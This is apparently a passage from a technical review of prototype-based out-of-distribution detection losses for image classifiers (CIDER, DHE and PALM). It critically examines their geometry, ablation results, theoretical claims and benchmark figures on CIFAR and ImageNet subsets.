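$$\text{Dispersion} = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\mu_i^\top\mu_j, \qquad \text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j} z_i^\top\mu_j$$

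Here $n_j$ is the number of images in class $j$. Both averages are converted to degrees, so a large dispersion angle and a small compactness angle are desirable. The separability measure is how much farther, in degrees, unknown images lie from their nearest prototype than known images do.

The next table gives the three measures for CIFAR-10 test images, with separability averaged over five unknown datasets. The half-angle, the margin and the distance of unknown images are calculated from the published figures. The margin is the half-angle minus the within-class angle, and the distance of unknown images, in the last column, is separability plus the within-class angle.

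| Training loss | Between prototypes | Half-angle | Within class | Margin | Separability | Unknown images to nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.17° | 33.6° | 24.53° | 9.1° | 12.04° | 36.6° |
| SupCon | 75.50° | 37.8° | 22.08° | 15.7° | 29.86° | 51.9° |
| CIDER | 87.53° | 43.8° | 21.35° | 22.4° | 42.51° | 63.9° |

On CIFAR-10, CIDER's margin at the halfway point is 6.7 degrees wider than SupCon's. Of this increase, 6.0 degrees come from the greater distance between prototypes and 0.7 from tighter classes.

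The last column does not fit the premise. With CIDER, unknown images lie on average about 64 degrees from the nearest prototype, 20 degrees beyond the limit for points halfway between two classes. With SupCon, they exceed the limit by 14 degrees. The estimate is rough because it combines averages, and because the within-class angle uses an image's own class while separability uses the nearest one, but these approximations are unlikely to explain a difference of 20 degrees. Most unknown images in these datasets must therefore lie off the arc between two typical prototypes.

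Unknown images could lie in at least two places. One is between several classes, since five prototypes at right angles to one another have a common midpoint about 63 degrees from each. An unknown image could also point partly outside the space that the ten prototypes span, which leaves 118 of the 128 dimensions free. The images are not scattered at random, because a random direction would be about 82 degrees from the nearest of ten well-separated prototypes. Ming and colleagues describe unknown inputs more loosely as "somewhere between ID clusters on the hypersphere". This covers points between several classes, but the half-angle then no longer limits their distance from the nearest prototype.

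Images from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD dataset for CIFAR-10, are a better test of the fox example. Their separability rises from 23.90 degrees with SupCon to 31.41 with CIDER. This gain of 7.5 degrees is close to the margin's increase of 6.7, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because between cross-entropy and SupCon the margin grows by a similar 6.6 degrees while separability rises by 16.8.

For images less like the known classes, switching from SupCon to CIDER often increases separability much more than the halfway argument predicts. The increase is 19.8 degrees for LSUN, 15.8 for iSUN and 14.0 for SVHN, but only 6.2 for Textures. Training with CIDER evidently moves many unknown images away from all known classes, and the halfway argument does not explain why.

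The separability measure does not depend much on the use of prototypes. When Ming and colleagues replaced each prototype with a random image of its class, CIDER's separability fell from 42.5 to 38.3 degrees.

### CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

In their main experiment, Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. CIDER lowered the average FPR95 from 60.22% for SupCon to 46.89% with the KNN score. They quote this improvement of 13.33 points in their abstract. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC, both in per cent, for each unknown dataset.

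| Unknown data | SupCon, KNN | CIDER, KNN |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.23 / 92.78 | 23.09 / 95.16 |
| Textures | 57.15 / 88.35 | 43.87 / 90.42 |
| LSUN | 48.99 / 89.30 | 16.16 / 96.33 |
| iSUN | 74.99 / 82.69 | 71.68 / 82.98 |
| Places365 | 80.74 / 77.58 | 79.63 / 73.43 |
| Average | 60.22 / 86.14 | 46.89 / 87.67 |

LSUN alone accounts for almost half of the average FPR95 improvement. FPR95 hardly changes on iSUN and Places365, where the detector accepts more than 70% of the images with either loss. Average AUROC rises by only 1.5 points because it falls by 4.2 points on Places365, which cancels part of the gains elsewhere. CIDER still accepts slightly fewer Places365 images at the 95% threshold, so it must separate them from in-distribution images less well at other thresholds.

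The result does not depend on the KNN score. With the Mahalanobis score, average FPR95 fell from 67.16% for SupCon to 44.39% for CIDER, although LSUN accounted for about 60% of that improvement. SupCon is not an unusually weak baseline either. Among the competing methods, the lowest average was 59.62%, from a network trained with both cross-entropy and SimCLR, a contrastive loss that needs no labels. CIDER also preserved classification accuracy, at 75.35% compared with 75.11% for SupCon and 74.59% for cross-entropy.

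On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, there was little room to improve on SupCon with KNN. CIDER's average FPR95 was 12.95%, compared with 13.66% for SupCon with KNN, and its AUROC was 97.26%, compared with 97.22%. CIDER had a lower FPR95 than SupCon with KNN on LSUN and iSUN but a higher one on SVHN, Places365 and Textures.

On the same data, CIDER raised separability by 42%, from 29.86 to 42.51 degrees, but reduced FPR95 by less than one point. This is because FPR95 depends on the unknown images closest to the known classes. SupCon already detected about 86% of the unknown images, and moving those further away does not reduce FPR95. Average separability is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of a new loss once most unknown images are easy to detect.

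For a larger test, Ming and colleagues selected 100 random classes from ImageNet and fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-34 for ten epochs, once with CIDER and once with SupCon. They froze the first three residual blocks and trained the last block and the projection head. The unknown images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures. With the KNN score, CIDER had a lower FPR95 and a higher AUROC than SupCon on all four sets. The paper shows these results in bar charts without exact values.

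The fine-tuning experiment tests the loss on larger and more varied photographs, but most of the encoder kept its weights from earlier training on ImageNet, which had already given it features for many kinds of object. The result shows that CIDER can improve such features within ten epochs. The experiment did not test how the loss performs when training a network on ImageNet from scratch.

All four of these unknown sets are also fairly distant from the known classes or differ from them in kind. For unknown images closer to the training classes, Ming and colleagues reported in the early draft that CIDER improved AUROC by 14.20 points over cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy is a much easier baseline than SupCon on the separability measure as well.

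### What the loss ablation shows

In an ablation to measure what each loss contributes, Ming and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with each loss alone and with both together. The table lists AUROC in per cent. Its last column comes from an earlier version of the paper, which gave the same values for the separate losses but different ones for the combination.

| Unknown data | Compactness only | Dispersion only | Both | Both, earlier version |
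|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.33 | 46.48 | 95.16 | 97.83 |
| Textures | 87.21 | 44.26 | 90.42 | 92.26 |
| LSUN | 85.75 | 69.81 | 96.33 | 92.79 |
| iSUN | 84.45 | 54.99 | 82.98 | 88.94 |
| Places365 | 79.63 | 54.76 | 73.43 | 74.87 |
| Average | 85.67 | 54.06 | 87.67 | 89.34 |

Adding the dispersion loss raises average AUROC by 2.0 points. Compactness alone does slightly worse than SupCon with KNN, which averaged 86.14%, so CIDER's advantage in average AUROC comes from the dispersion loss. This is the paper's best evidence that dispersion is key.

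The change varies widely across datasets, though. LSUN gains 10.6 points, SVHN 3.8 and Textures 3.2, while Places365 loses 6.2 and iSUN 1.5. Without LSUN, the average over the other four datasets falls slightly, from 85.7% to 85.5%. A benchmark with a different scene dataset in place of LSUN could have shown no benefit.

Over three training runs of the full method, AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.9 points on iSUN and 3.9 on Places365, so the iSUN loss could easily be noise. The Places365 loss is less likely to be noise because it also appears in the earlier version, at 4.8 points. In that version, iSUN gained 4.5 points and the average without LSUN rose by 2.8. Across both versions, dispersion helps on SVHN, Textures and LSUN and hurts on Places365, but on iSUN it helps only in the earlier version.

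The performance drop on Places365 may be due to overlap with CIFAR-100, which includes classes such as forest, mountain, road and sea. A photograph of a forest path would belong close to a known class even though it counts as out-of-distribution, and spreading the classes would not move it away. Repeating the ablation on the cleaned Places365 images from OpenOOD would show how much of the drop comes from this overlap.

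Training with the dispersion loss alone fails, with an average AUROC of 54.06% and a classification accuracy of 2.03%, about twice the chance level for 100 classes. This is unsurprising because the loss depends only on the prototypes, so it can push the average directions of the classes apart while the images of each class remain scattered. The network then has no compact clusters to compare an unknown image with, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much dispersion helps once clusters exist.

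Detection on CIFAR-100 changed little as $\lambda_c$ varied from 0.5 to 2, a fourfold change in the relative weight of dispersion, and was best between 1 and 2. This suggests that CIDER does not need a carefully tuned amount of repulsion. However, Ming and colleagues did not publish the prototype angles for these runs. They measured geometry on CIFAR-10 but removed the losses one at a time on CIFAR-100, so we cannot directly compare how far the prototypes moved with how much detection improved.

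Compactness accounts for most of the performance. It also separates the classes well enough to classify them, with an accuracy of 75.19% on its own and 75.35% with dispersion. Adding dispersion improves detection of some kinds of unknown image but worsens it on Places365, so calling dispersion "key" is too strong as a general claim.

### Comparison with ProxyAnchor

Ming and colleagues also support their claim by comparing CIDER with ProxyAnchor, a loss that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020 for learning distances between images. ProxyAnchor gives each class a reference vector, called a proxy. Like CIDER's compactness loss, it pulls the images in a batch toward their own class's proxy and pushes them away from the others, but it has no term that compares one proxy with another.

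On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 34.00% for ProxyAnchor and 12.95% for CIDER, although their classification accuracies were almost equal at 94.21% and 94.58%. Ming and colleagues attribute the 21.05-point difference in FPR95 to explicit dispersion. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 66.03% for ProxyAnchor and 46.89% for CIDER.

ProxyAnchor and CIDER differ in more than dispersion. ProxyAnchor starts from random proxies and learns them by gradient descent, whereas CIDER estimates its prototypes from embeddings. They also use different formulas to weight the images. When Ming and colleagues made CIDER's prototypes learnable, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose by about five points, so the prototype update method may explain part of the gap.

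CIDER's compactness loss alone is a closer comparison to ProxyAnchor, because neither has a term between prototypes. On CIFAR-100, the compactness loss alone had an average AUROC of 85.67%, compared with 84.78% for ProxyAnchor. About 0.9 of the 2.9 points between ProxyAnchor and CIDER are therefore present without the dispersion loss.

The size of the gap also depends on the network and the training setup. In the early draft, Ming and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with DenseNet-101, another convolutional network, using batches of 128 images and the Mahalanobis score. ProxyAnchor's average FPR95 was 17.97%, eight points above CIDER's 10.00%. It was also better than SupCon's 22.19%, although ProxyAnchor had been far behind SupCon with ResNet-18.

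The results for individual datasets agree with the ablation. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, ProxyAnchor had a higher AUROC than CIDER on Places365 (79.84% vs. 73.43%) and iSUN (84.96% vs. 82.98%), and a lower FPR95 on both. These are the two datasets on which adding the dispersion loss reduced CIDER's AUROC in the final version of the paper. CIDER's large advantages were on SVHN, LSUN and Textures, where the dispersion loss had helped in the ablation.

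## DHE: prototypes spread apart before training and then held fixed

CIDER's prototypes move throughout training because they are running averages of embeddings that keep changing. *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced DHE, which spreads the prototypes as far apart as possible and freezes them before training. The network then learns to move each image's embedding toward the prototype of its class. Earlier work on classification had also used fixed prototypes. In all of DHE's experiments, a simple formula can replace the optimisation that spreads the prototypes apart.

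### Placement first, training second

DHE is designed to give every pair of its $C$ prototypes the same cosine, $-1/(C-1)$. This is the lowest value that all pairs can share, and the resulting arrangement is called a simplex. The angle between prototypes is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for a hundred.

The prototypes start as the average embeddings of each class in the initial network. Gradient descent then moves the prototypes alone to reduce the angular spread loss:

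$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{as}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne i} \exp\left(\frac{\big(\mu_i^\top\mu_j + \frac{1}{C-1}\big)^2}{\tau}\right)$$

When every pair has the target cosine, each exponential equals 1 and the loss is zero. Any deviation makes the loss positive, so it also pulls together prototypes that are too far apart, whereas CIDER's dispersion loss only pushes them apart.

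DHE trains the encoder and projection head to minimise the prototype-enhanced contrastive loss, which is CIDER's compactness loss with the prototypes held fixed instead of updated during training. DHE also keeps CIDER's main training settings, including the 128-dimensional embeddings.

### In what sense the dispersion is maximal

Zou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the sum of squared distances between prototypes. For unit vectors,

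$$\sum_{i<j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2 = C^2 - \Big\lVert\sum_i \mu_i\Big\rVert^2 \le C^2$$

A simplex reaches this bound because its vectors sum to zero. According to the theorem, only a simplex does, which is true for two or three classes but false for four or more. With four classes, placing two prototypes at the north pole and two at the south pole also reaches the bound of 16, even though the classes in each pair share a prototype. The error does not affect the method, because a simplex does maximise the smallest distance between any two prototypes, and the angular spread loss is designed to produce equal cosines.

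Zou and colleagues also argue that their loss avoids the poor local optima in which CIDER may get stuck. They liken minimising it to minimising a quadratic function. The loss is not quadratic in the prototypes, but it is convex in their pairwise cosines. For such functions, a standard result rules out local minima worse than the global minimum when there are more dimensions than classes. The same result applies to CIDER's dispersion loss if gradient descent can move the prototypes freely. The problem for CIDER is that its prototypes must follow the embeddings, and on CIFAR-10 they ended up only 87.5 degrees apart on average.

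### Writing the simplex down

No optimisation is necessary when the embedding has at least $C-1$ dimensions. Take the $C$ standard basis vectors $e_c$, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, subtract their mean and rescale to length one:

$$\mu_c = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(e_c - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\right)$$

For three classes, the basis vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting the mean from the first gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which has length $\sqrt{2/3}$. Dividing by that length gives

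$$\mu_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(2,-1,-1), \quad \mu_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(-1,2,-1), \quad \mu_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(-1,-1,2)$$

The inner product of any two of the three vectors is $(-2-2+1)/6 = -1/2$, so they are 120 degrees apart. The vectors sum to zero, so they lie in a plane, where they can be rotated to (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). For a hundred classes in 128 dimensions, the formula gives 100 of each vector's coordinates, and the other 28 are zero.

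DHE's optimisation reaches the same arrangement up to a rotation. All pairs of classes end up at the same angle, so starting from class averages doesn't preserve any similarity between classes. All of DHE's experiments use ten or a hundred classes in 128 dimensions, so the formula would have been enough.

Optimising the prototypes becomes useful when there are more classes than dimensions plus one, as with ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 128 dimensions. No simplex with that many vertices exists in that space, so the angular spread loss cannot reach zero. DHE's published procedure repeats the update until the loss is zero, so it would need a different stopping rule in this case.

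### Earlier networks with fixed prototypes

In *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks*, Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek (2019) kept the prototypes fixed during training to avoid what they call a chicken-or-egg dilemma, in which training moves images toward prototypes that are themselves averages of the images. They first spread the prototypes apart, using gradient descent to reduce the cosine similarity between each prototype and its nearest neighbour, and then trained the network to align its outputs with the prototypes.

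The method works with fewer dimensions than classes. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-32 reached an accuracy of 65.0% with 100 dimensions, 63.0% with 25 and 51.1% with 10. With 100 dimensions, the prototypes could form an exact simplex, with every pair 90.6 degrees apart. The optimised placement fell slightly short of this, as its closest two prototypes were about 87 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.05).

*Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix* (Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues, 2022) replaced the optimisation with a recursion that builds the simplex in $C-1$ dimensions. The recursion starts with +1 and −1 on a line. To go from $k$ classes to $k+1$, it places the new class at 1 on a new axis, moves the old vectors to $-1/k$ on that axis and multiplies their other coordinates by $\sqrt{1-1/k^2}$. The network multiplies its output by this fixed matrix before the softmax, without scaling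 the output to length one.

Making the prototype matrix learnable reduced classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the fixed matrix reached 76.23% accuracy, compared with 71.58% for the method of Mettes and colleagues. The two methods use different training losses, so prototype placement may explain only part of the difference.

Three years before DHE, Kasarla and colleagues also tested OOD detection, using a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with and without the matrix. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in per cent. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class outputs.

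| Unknown data and score | Without matrix | With matrix |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, energy | 85.76 / 73.94 | 78.86 / 85.42 |
| SVHN, Mahalanobis | 44.02 / 90.48 | 35.88 / 91.45 |
| Places365, energy | 80.87 / 75.17 | 81.36 / 76.01 |
| Places365, Mahalanobis | 88.83 / 67.87 | 89.16 / 69.33 |

The matrix clearly helped on SVHN, but on Places365 it raised AUROC only slightly and made FPR95 slightly worse. The large gains are on SVHN's house numbers, which look nothing like the CIFAR-100 classes, so the figures don't support Kasarla and colleagues' conclusion that separation is especially valuable for near-OOD data.

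### The argument that dispersion lowers the false positive rate

DHE also gives a theoretical argument for why spreading prototypes apart should help. Let $r_{\text{in}}$ be the average distance between an embedding and its own prototype, and $r_{\text{out}}$ the average distance between prototypes. Zou and colleagues present a theorem that the false positive rate of any distance-based score is proportional to $r_{\text{in}}/r_{\text{out}}$.

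The proof first sets a threshold that rejects at most 5% of ID images whatever the distribution of their scores. By Chebyshev's inequality, a threshold about 4.5 standard deviations below the mean score is low enough. The detector then accepts everything within some radius $\rho$ of a prototype, and the proof treats this region as $C$ balls in $d$ dimensions. It also assumes that unknown inputs become more thinly spread as the embedding space grows, and that the radius of this space is proportional to $r_{\text{out}}$. With constants $a$ and $b$, the result is

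$$\text{FPR} = a\,C\left(\frac{\rho}{b\,r_{\text{out}}}\right)^{d}$$

The last step replaces $\rho$ with $r_{\text{in}}$ and drops the exponent $d$, which leaves a quantity that moves in the same direction as the original expression but is not proportional to it. Moving the prototypes from 60 to 90 degrees apart multiplies their distance by $\sqrt2$. In 128 dimensions, with $\rho$ unchanged, the original formula then predicts a false positive rate $2^{64}$ times lower, while treating the rate as proportional to the simplified quantity predicts a fall of 29%.

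The assumption about the embedding space is a more serious problem. Spreading the prototypes does not enlarge the unit hypersphere. If unknown images were scattered evenly over the sphere, the accepted regions would contain the same share of them wherever the prototypes were, as long as the regions did not overlap. Moving overlapping regions apart would increase that share. Dispersion can therefore help only if unknown images are unevenly distributed, for instance because they gather between classes.

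Real unknown images are unevenly distributed. In CIDER's experiments on CIFAR-10, they lay closer to the known classes than random directions would. In the proof, the constant $a$ stands for the density of unknown images in the accepted region. Training can change this density by moving unknown images toward or away from known classes, so the proof leaves out much of the problem by treating it as constant.

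### Testing the angle directly

Zou and colleagues also tested the prediction by training on CIFAR-100 with all prototypes at a chosen angle. The table gives FPR95 in per cent with the KNN score.

| Angle | SVHN | Textures | LSUN | iSUN | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 21.23 | 46.54 | 54.42 | 70.57 | 83.14 | 55.18 |
| 60° | 21.61 | 44.98 | 36.52 | 59.72 | 80.69 | 48.70 |
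| 90° | 20.69 | 43.69 | 15.57 | 65.74 | 80.76 | 45.29 |
| 90.6° (simplex) | 18.46 | 32.82 | 14.59 | 67.53 | 84.20 | 43.52 |

The average fell at every step, as the theorem predicts, but LSUN accounts for about two thirds of the total drop. Detection on iSUN and Places365 was best at 60 degrees. The average fell by 7% from 60 to 90 degrees, far less than either version of the formula predicts.

The last step widens the angle by only 0.6 degrees, yet FPR95 on Textures drops by almost 11 points. Variation between training runs is a more plausible explanation than such a small change in geometry, because the standard deviation over three runs of DHE was 3.5 points on Textures and 3.7 on the average. The experiment therefore supports wide angles over narrow ones on average, but it doesn't show that an exact simplex is better than right angles.

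### Detection results

The main experiment trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and used the same five unknown datasets. In their abstract, Zou and colleagues claim a 5.37% reduction in FPR95. This figure is in percentage points: with the KNN score, FPR95 was 48.89% for CIDER and 43.52% for DHE. The relative reduction is 11%. The next table compares average FPR95 in per cent and includes the CIDER results from Ming and colleagues' own paper.

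| Score | SupCon | CIDER, run by Zou and colleagues | CIDER, as first published | DHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 62.21 | 48.89 | 46.89 | 43.52 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.33 | 49.37 | 44.39 | 44.61 |

Compared with CIDER's original figures, DHE's gain shrinks to 3.4 points with KNN and disappears with Mahalanobis. Most of the difference between the two CIDER runs comes from LSUN, where FPR95 with KNN was 32.76% in the new run and 16.16% in the original. LSUN also accounts for about two thirds of DHE's reported gain. Over three training runs, DHE averaged 44.19% with KNN, slightly worse than the headline figure.

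The AUROC comparison also contains an error. The paper reports an average of 87.82% for DHE and 87.39% for CIDER with KNN, but the five values it lists for CIDER average 88.60%, which would put CIDER ahead. Either the average or one of the five values is wrong. CIDER's 79.91% on Places365 is most likely the error, because a value near 73.9% would produce the reported average and Ming and colleagues had obtained 73.43%.

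The gains in the other experiments were smaller. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DHE had an FPR95 of 10.81%, compared with 13.35% for CIDER. ReweightOOD, a contrastive method with a reweighted loss, reached 11.61%, slightly better than DHE's average of 11.89% over three runs. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a pre-trained ResNet-50 fine-tuned for ten epochs, DHE reached 30.87% and CIDER 32.10%, and nearly all of this gain came from iNaturalist. DHE did not reduce classification accuracy, which was 75.74% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.53% for CIDER.

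The claim that DHE more than doubles computational efficiency refers to training time compared with CIDER. On CIFAR-100, an epoch took 131.32 seconds with CIDER and 49.98 with DHE, a factor of 2.6. DHE was no faster than SupCon, which took 49.78 seconds. Zou and colleagues attribute CIDER's extra time to its moving-average updates. Combining CIDER's separate updates within each batch would probably save much of that time.

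### Cats, dogs and trucks

Because the prototypes are fixed, their separation does not depend on how training goes. However, a simplex places all prototypes equally far apart, so the cat prototype is as far from the dog prototype as from the truck prototype. The prototypes therefore contain no information about which classes are alike, and the network must separate similar classes as widely as unrelated ones.

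Mettes and colleagues tested the effect of adding information about class similarity. They ranked the similarities between classes using word embeddings of the class names, and added a loss that encouraged the prototypes to follow the same ranking. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 28.7% to 37.0% with five dimensions and from 51.1% to 57.0% with ten, but lowered it from 65.0% to 63.8% with 100. The added information thus helped when the space was too small to separate all the classes well, but not with 100 dimensions, the one setting with just enough dimensions for a simplex.

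These results concern classification. Neither the DHE experiments nor those of Kasarla and colleagues compare a simplex with a similarity-based layout for detection, where a simplex could help or hurt. Its wider angle between cats and dogs leaves more room for a fox image to fall between them, but a network forced to exaggerate the differences between cats and dogs may push the fox firmly into one of the two classes. Near-OOD images would be the best test, but DHE's CIFAR experiments include almost none.

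*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) provides indirect evidence from a comparison of the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers that clustered the images of each class more tightly were better at detecting unknown images (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for learning new classes (−0.60). The paper therefore uses a fixed simplex only in the projector, where tight clusters help detection, and adds a loss that keeps the encoder's features varied. The correlations suggest that discarding detail makes it harder to learn new classes more than it makes it harder to detect unknown ones. However, they concern how tightly each class clusters, so they do not show whether equal spacing between classes helps or hurts.

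## PALM: several prototypes per class

CIDER and DHE gather each class around a single direction. PALM gives each class six prototypes, so different kinds of image in a class can gather around different prototypes. However, its loss also pulls the prototypes of a class toward one another, which works against having several. On CIFAR-100, PALM detects unknown images much better than CIDER, but on CIFAR-10 its average FPR95 is slightly worse.

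### The objection to a single prototype

Lu and colleagues argue that the images of a class are often too varied to fit tightly around one direction. Suppose they fall into two groups 60 degrees apart. The best single prototype lies halfway between the groups, 30 degrees from each. An unknown image could be just as close to this prototype if it lay 30 degrees away, at right angles to the arc that joins the groups. With a prototype at the centre of each group, the known images lie close to a prototype, while the unknown image is 41 degrees from both.

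A network could avoid this problem by moving the two groups together, as a single-prototype loss trains it to do. The objection therefore depends on how well that training works. Lu and colleagues measured the cosine between CIFAR-100 images and their nearest prototype after CIDER training. Some images had a cosine near zero, meaning they were almost at right angles to the prototype. With PALM, far fewer images had a cosine below 0.8.

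This comparison favours PALM because it uses the distance to the nearest prototype, and PALM has 600 prototypes instead of 100. Extra prototypes shorten that distance even if the embeddings are no better. A cosine near zero also doesn't prove that a class needs more prototypes, because a mislabelled or very unusual photograph could be far from all six prototypes of its class.

### A mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions

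PALM models each class $c$ as a mixture of $K$ vMF distributions with a shared concentration $\kappa$. Each distribution has its own prototype $\mu_{c,k}$ as its mean direction:

$$p(z_i \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w^c_{i,k}\, Z_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\,\mu_{c,k}^\top z_i)$$

The weight $w^c_{i,k}$ expresses how strongly image $i$ belongs to prototype $k$. As in CIDER, Bayes' rule turns the densities into a class probability, and the loss is its negative logarithm with $\tau = 1/\kappa$:

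$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{k} w^{y_i}_{i,k}\exp(\mu_{y_i,k}^\top z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{c}\sum_{k} w^{c}_{i,k}\exp(\mu_{c,k}^\top z_i/\tau)}$$

With one prototype per class and all weights equal to 1, this is CIDER's compactness loss. With several prototypes per class, the numerator pulls an image mainly toward the prototypes already close to it. For example, suppose an image has equal weights on two prototypes, and its cosine similarities to them are 0.9 and 0.3. At $\tau = 0.1$, the closer prototype supplies more than 99% of the numerator, so the other hardly pulls on the image.

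PALM's weights differ between images and depend on the embeddings, unlike those of an ordinary mixture model, which are the same for all images and describe how common each group is. The expression above is therefore not a true probability density. The denominator also requires weights for the prototypes of other classes, but Lu and colleagues don't specify these, since they only describe how to assign images to prototypes of their own class.

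### Balanced assignment with Sinkhorn–Knopp

If every image were assigned to its closest prototype, one prototype could receive all images of a class and leave the other five unused. PALM prevents this with an assignment step that gives all prototypes of a class the same total weight. The step comes from SwAV, a method for learning visual features without labels introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020).

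For the $B$ images of a class in a batch, the weights form a matrix $W$ with one row per prototype and one column per image. PALM chooses the matrix that maximises

$$\sum_{k,i} W_{k,i}\,\mu_k^\top z_i \;-\; \varepsilon\sum_{k,i} W_{k,i}\log W_{k,i}$$

under the condition that every row adds up to $1/K$ and every column to $1/B$. The left-hand sum favours assigning images to nearby prototypes. The right-hand sum is an entropy term that spreads the weight of each image over several prototypes, more evenly when $\varepsilon$ is larger. This kind of problem is known as entropy-regularised optimal transport. Its solution has the form

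$$W = \text{diag}(u)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P^\top Z}{\varepsilon}\right)\text{diag}(v)$$

where $P$ and $Z$ hold the prototypes and embeddings as columns, and $u$ and $v$ rescale the rows and columns. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds these factors by scaling the rows to their required totals, then the columns, and repeating. PALM adopts SwAV's settings of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and three iterations.

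In a small example with two prototypes and four images, A to D, each image has a total weight of 1 for simplicity, so each prototype should receive 2. All four images have a cosine of 0.90 with prototype 1, while their cosines with prototype 2 are 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Dividing the cosines by 0.05, taking exponentials and removing a common factor gives the rows 1, 1, 1, 1 for prototype 1 and 0.05, 0.14, 0.37, 1.00 for prototype 2.

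The rows add up to 4 and 1.55, so the algorithm multiplies them by 0.50 and 1.29 to bring both totals to 2. The columns now add up to 0.56, 0.67, 0.97 and 1.79. Dividing each column by its total completes the first iteration. The table shows how much of each image's weight goes to prototype 1, and prototype 2 receives the rest.

| Weight on prototype 1 | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
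| Without balancing | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 3.06 |
| After one iteration | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 2.42 |
| After two | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| After three | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2.02 |

Image C is closer to prototype 1 but is assigned mostly to prototype 2, because A and B are stronger matches for prototype 1. Three iterations bring the totals to within about 1% of balance.

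PALM balances each class separately, so it balances over far fewer images at a time than SwAV, which Caron and colleagues trained with batches of 4,096. Lu and colleagues list a batch size of 512 for the competing methods. At that size, a batch contains only about five different images from each CIFAR-100 class, to be shared among six prototypes. Even if all five belonged to the same natural group, the balance condition would spread them over all the prototypes. A single assignment can therefore reveal little about the structure of a class, and PALM depends on averaging over many batches.

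### Pruning, updating and the order of a training step

After balancing, PALM sets the smallest of an image's six weights to zero and keeps the other five. Lu and colleagues reason that a prototype far from an image probably represents a different group and should not move toward the image.

Each prototype then moves toward the weighted sum of the embeddings of its class:

$$\mu_{c,k} \leftarrow \text{normalise}\Big(\alpha\,\mu_{c,k} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} w^c_{i,k}\, z_i\Big)$$

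The default update factor is 0.999, so prototypes move much more slowly than in CIDER. SwAV trains its prototypes by gradient descent, but Lu and colleagues argue that a moving average keeps the assignments more consistent from batch to batch.

Each training step computes the embeddings, assigns and prunes the weights, updates the prototypes, and then evaluates the losses. Gradients flow through the updated prototypes to the embeddings that contributed to them, and from there to the network. PALM then treats the prototypes as constants until the next update.

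### A loss that pulls a class's prototypes together

The mixture loss compares images with prototypes. PALM adds a prototype contrastive loss that compares the prototypes with one another. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the APEX paper, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pc}} = -\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k}\log\frac{\sum_{k'\ne k}\exp(\mu_{c,k}^\top\mu_{c,k'}/\tau_p)}{\sum_{c'\ne c}\sum_{k'}\exp(\mu_{c,k}^\top\mu_{c',k'}/\tau_p)}$$

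when every class has $K$ prototypes. The numerator rewards closeness to prototypes of the same class, and the denominator penalises closeness to those of other classes. PALM minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{pc}}$ with $\lambda = 1$. The temperature is 0.1 in the mixture loss and 0.5 in the contrastive loss.

The PALM paper's formula is ambiguous about which prototypes belong in the denominator. In the PID paper, *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) include the other prototypes of the same class as well. They interpret the loss as a prior that favours compact, well-separated classes.

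Lu and colleagues do not discuss a consequence that follows from either version of the formula: taken alone, the contrastive loss is lowest when all prototypes of a class merge into one. The numerator is largest when every pair of prototypes in a class has a cosine of 1. Merging also helps the denominator, because the sum of the cosines between all ordered pairs from different classes is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{c,k}\mu_{c,k}\Big\rVert^2 - \sum_c\Big\lVert\sum_k\mu_{c,k}\Big\rVert^2 \;\ge\; -CK^2$$

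This sum reaches its lower limit only if the prototypes of each class coincide and the class directions cancel out. With enough dimensions, the minimum of the whole loss is a simplex with six identical prototypes at each corner. DHE fixes the same arrangement before training, but with one prototype per class.

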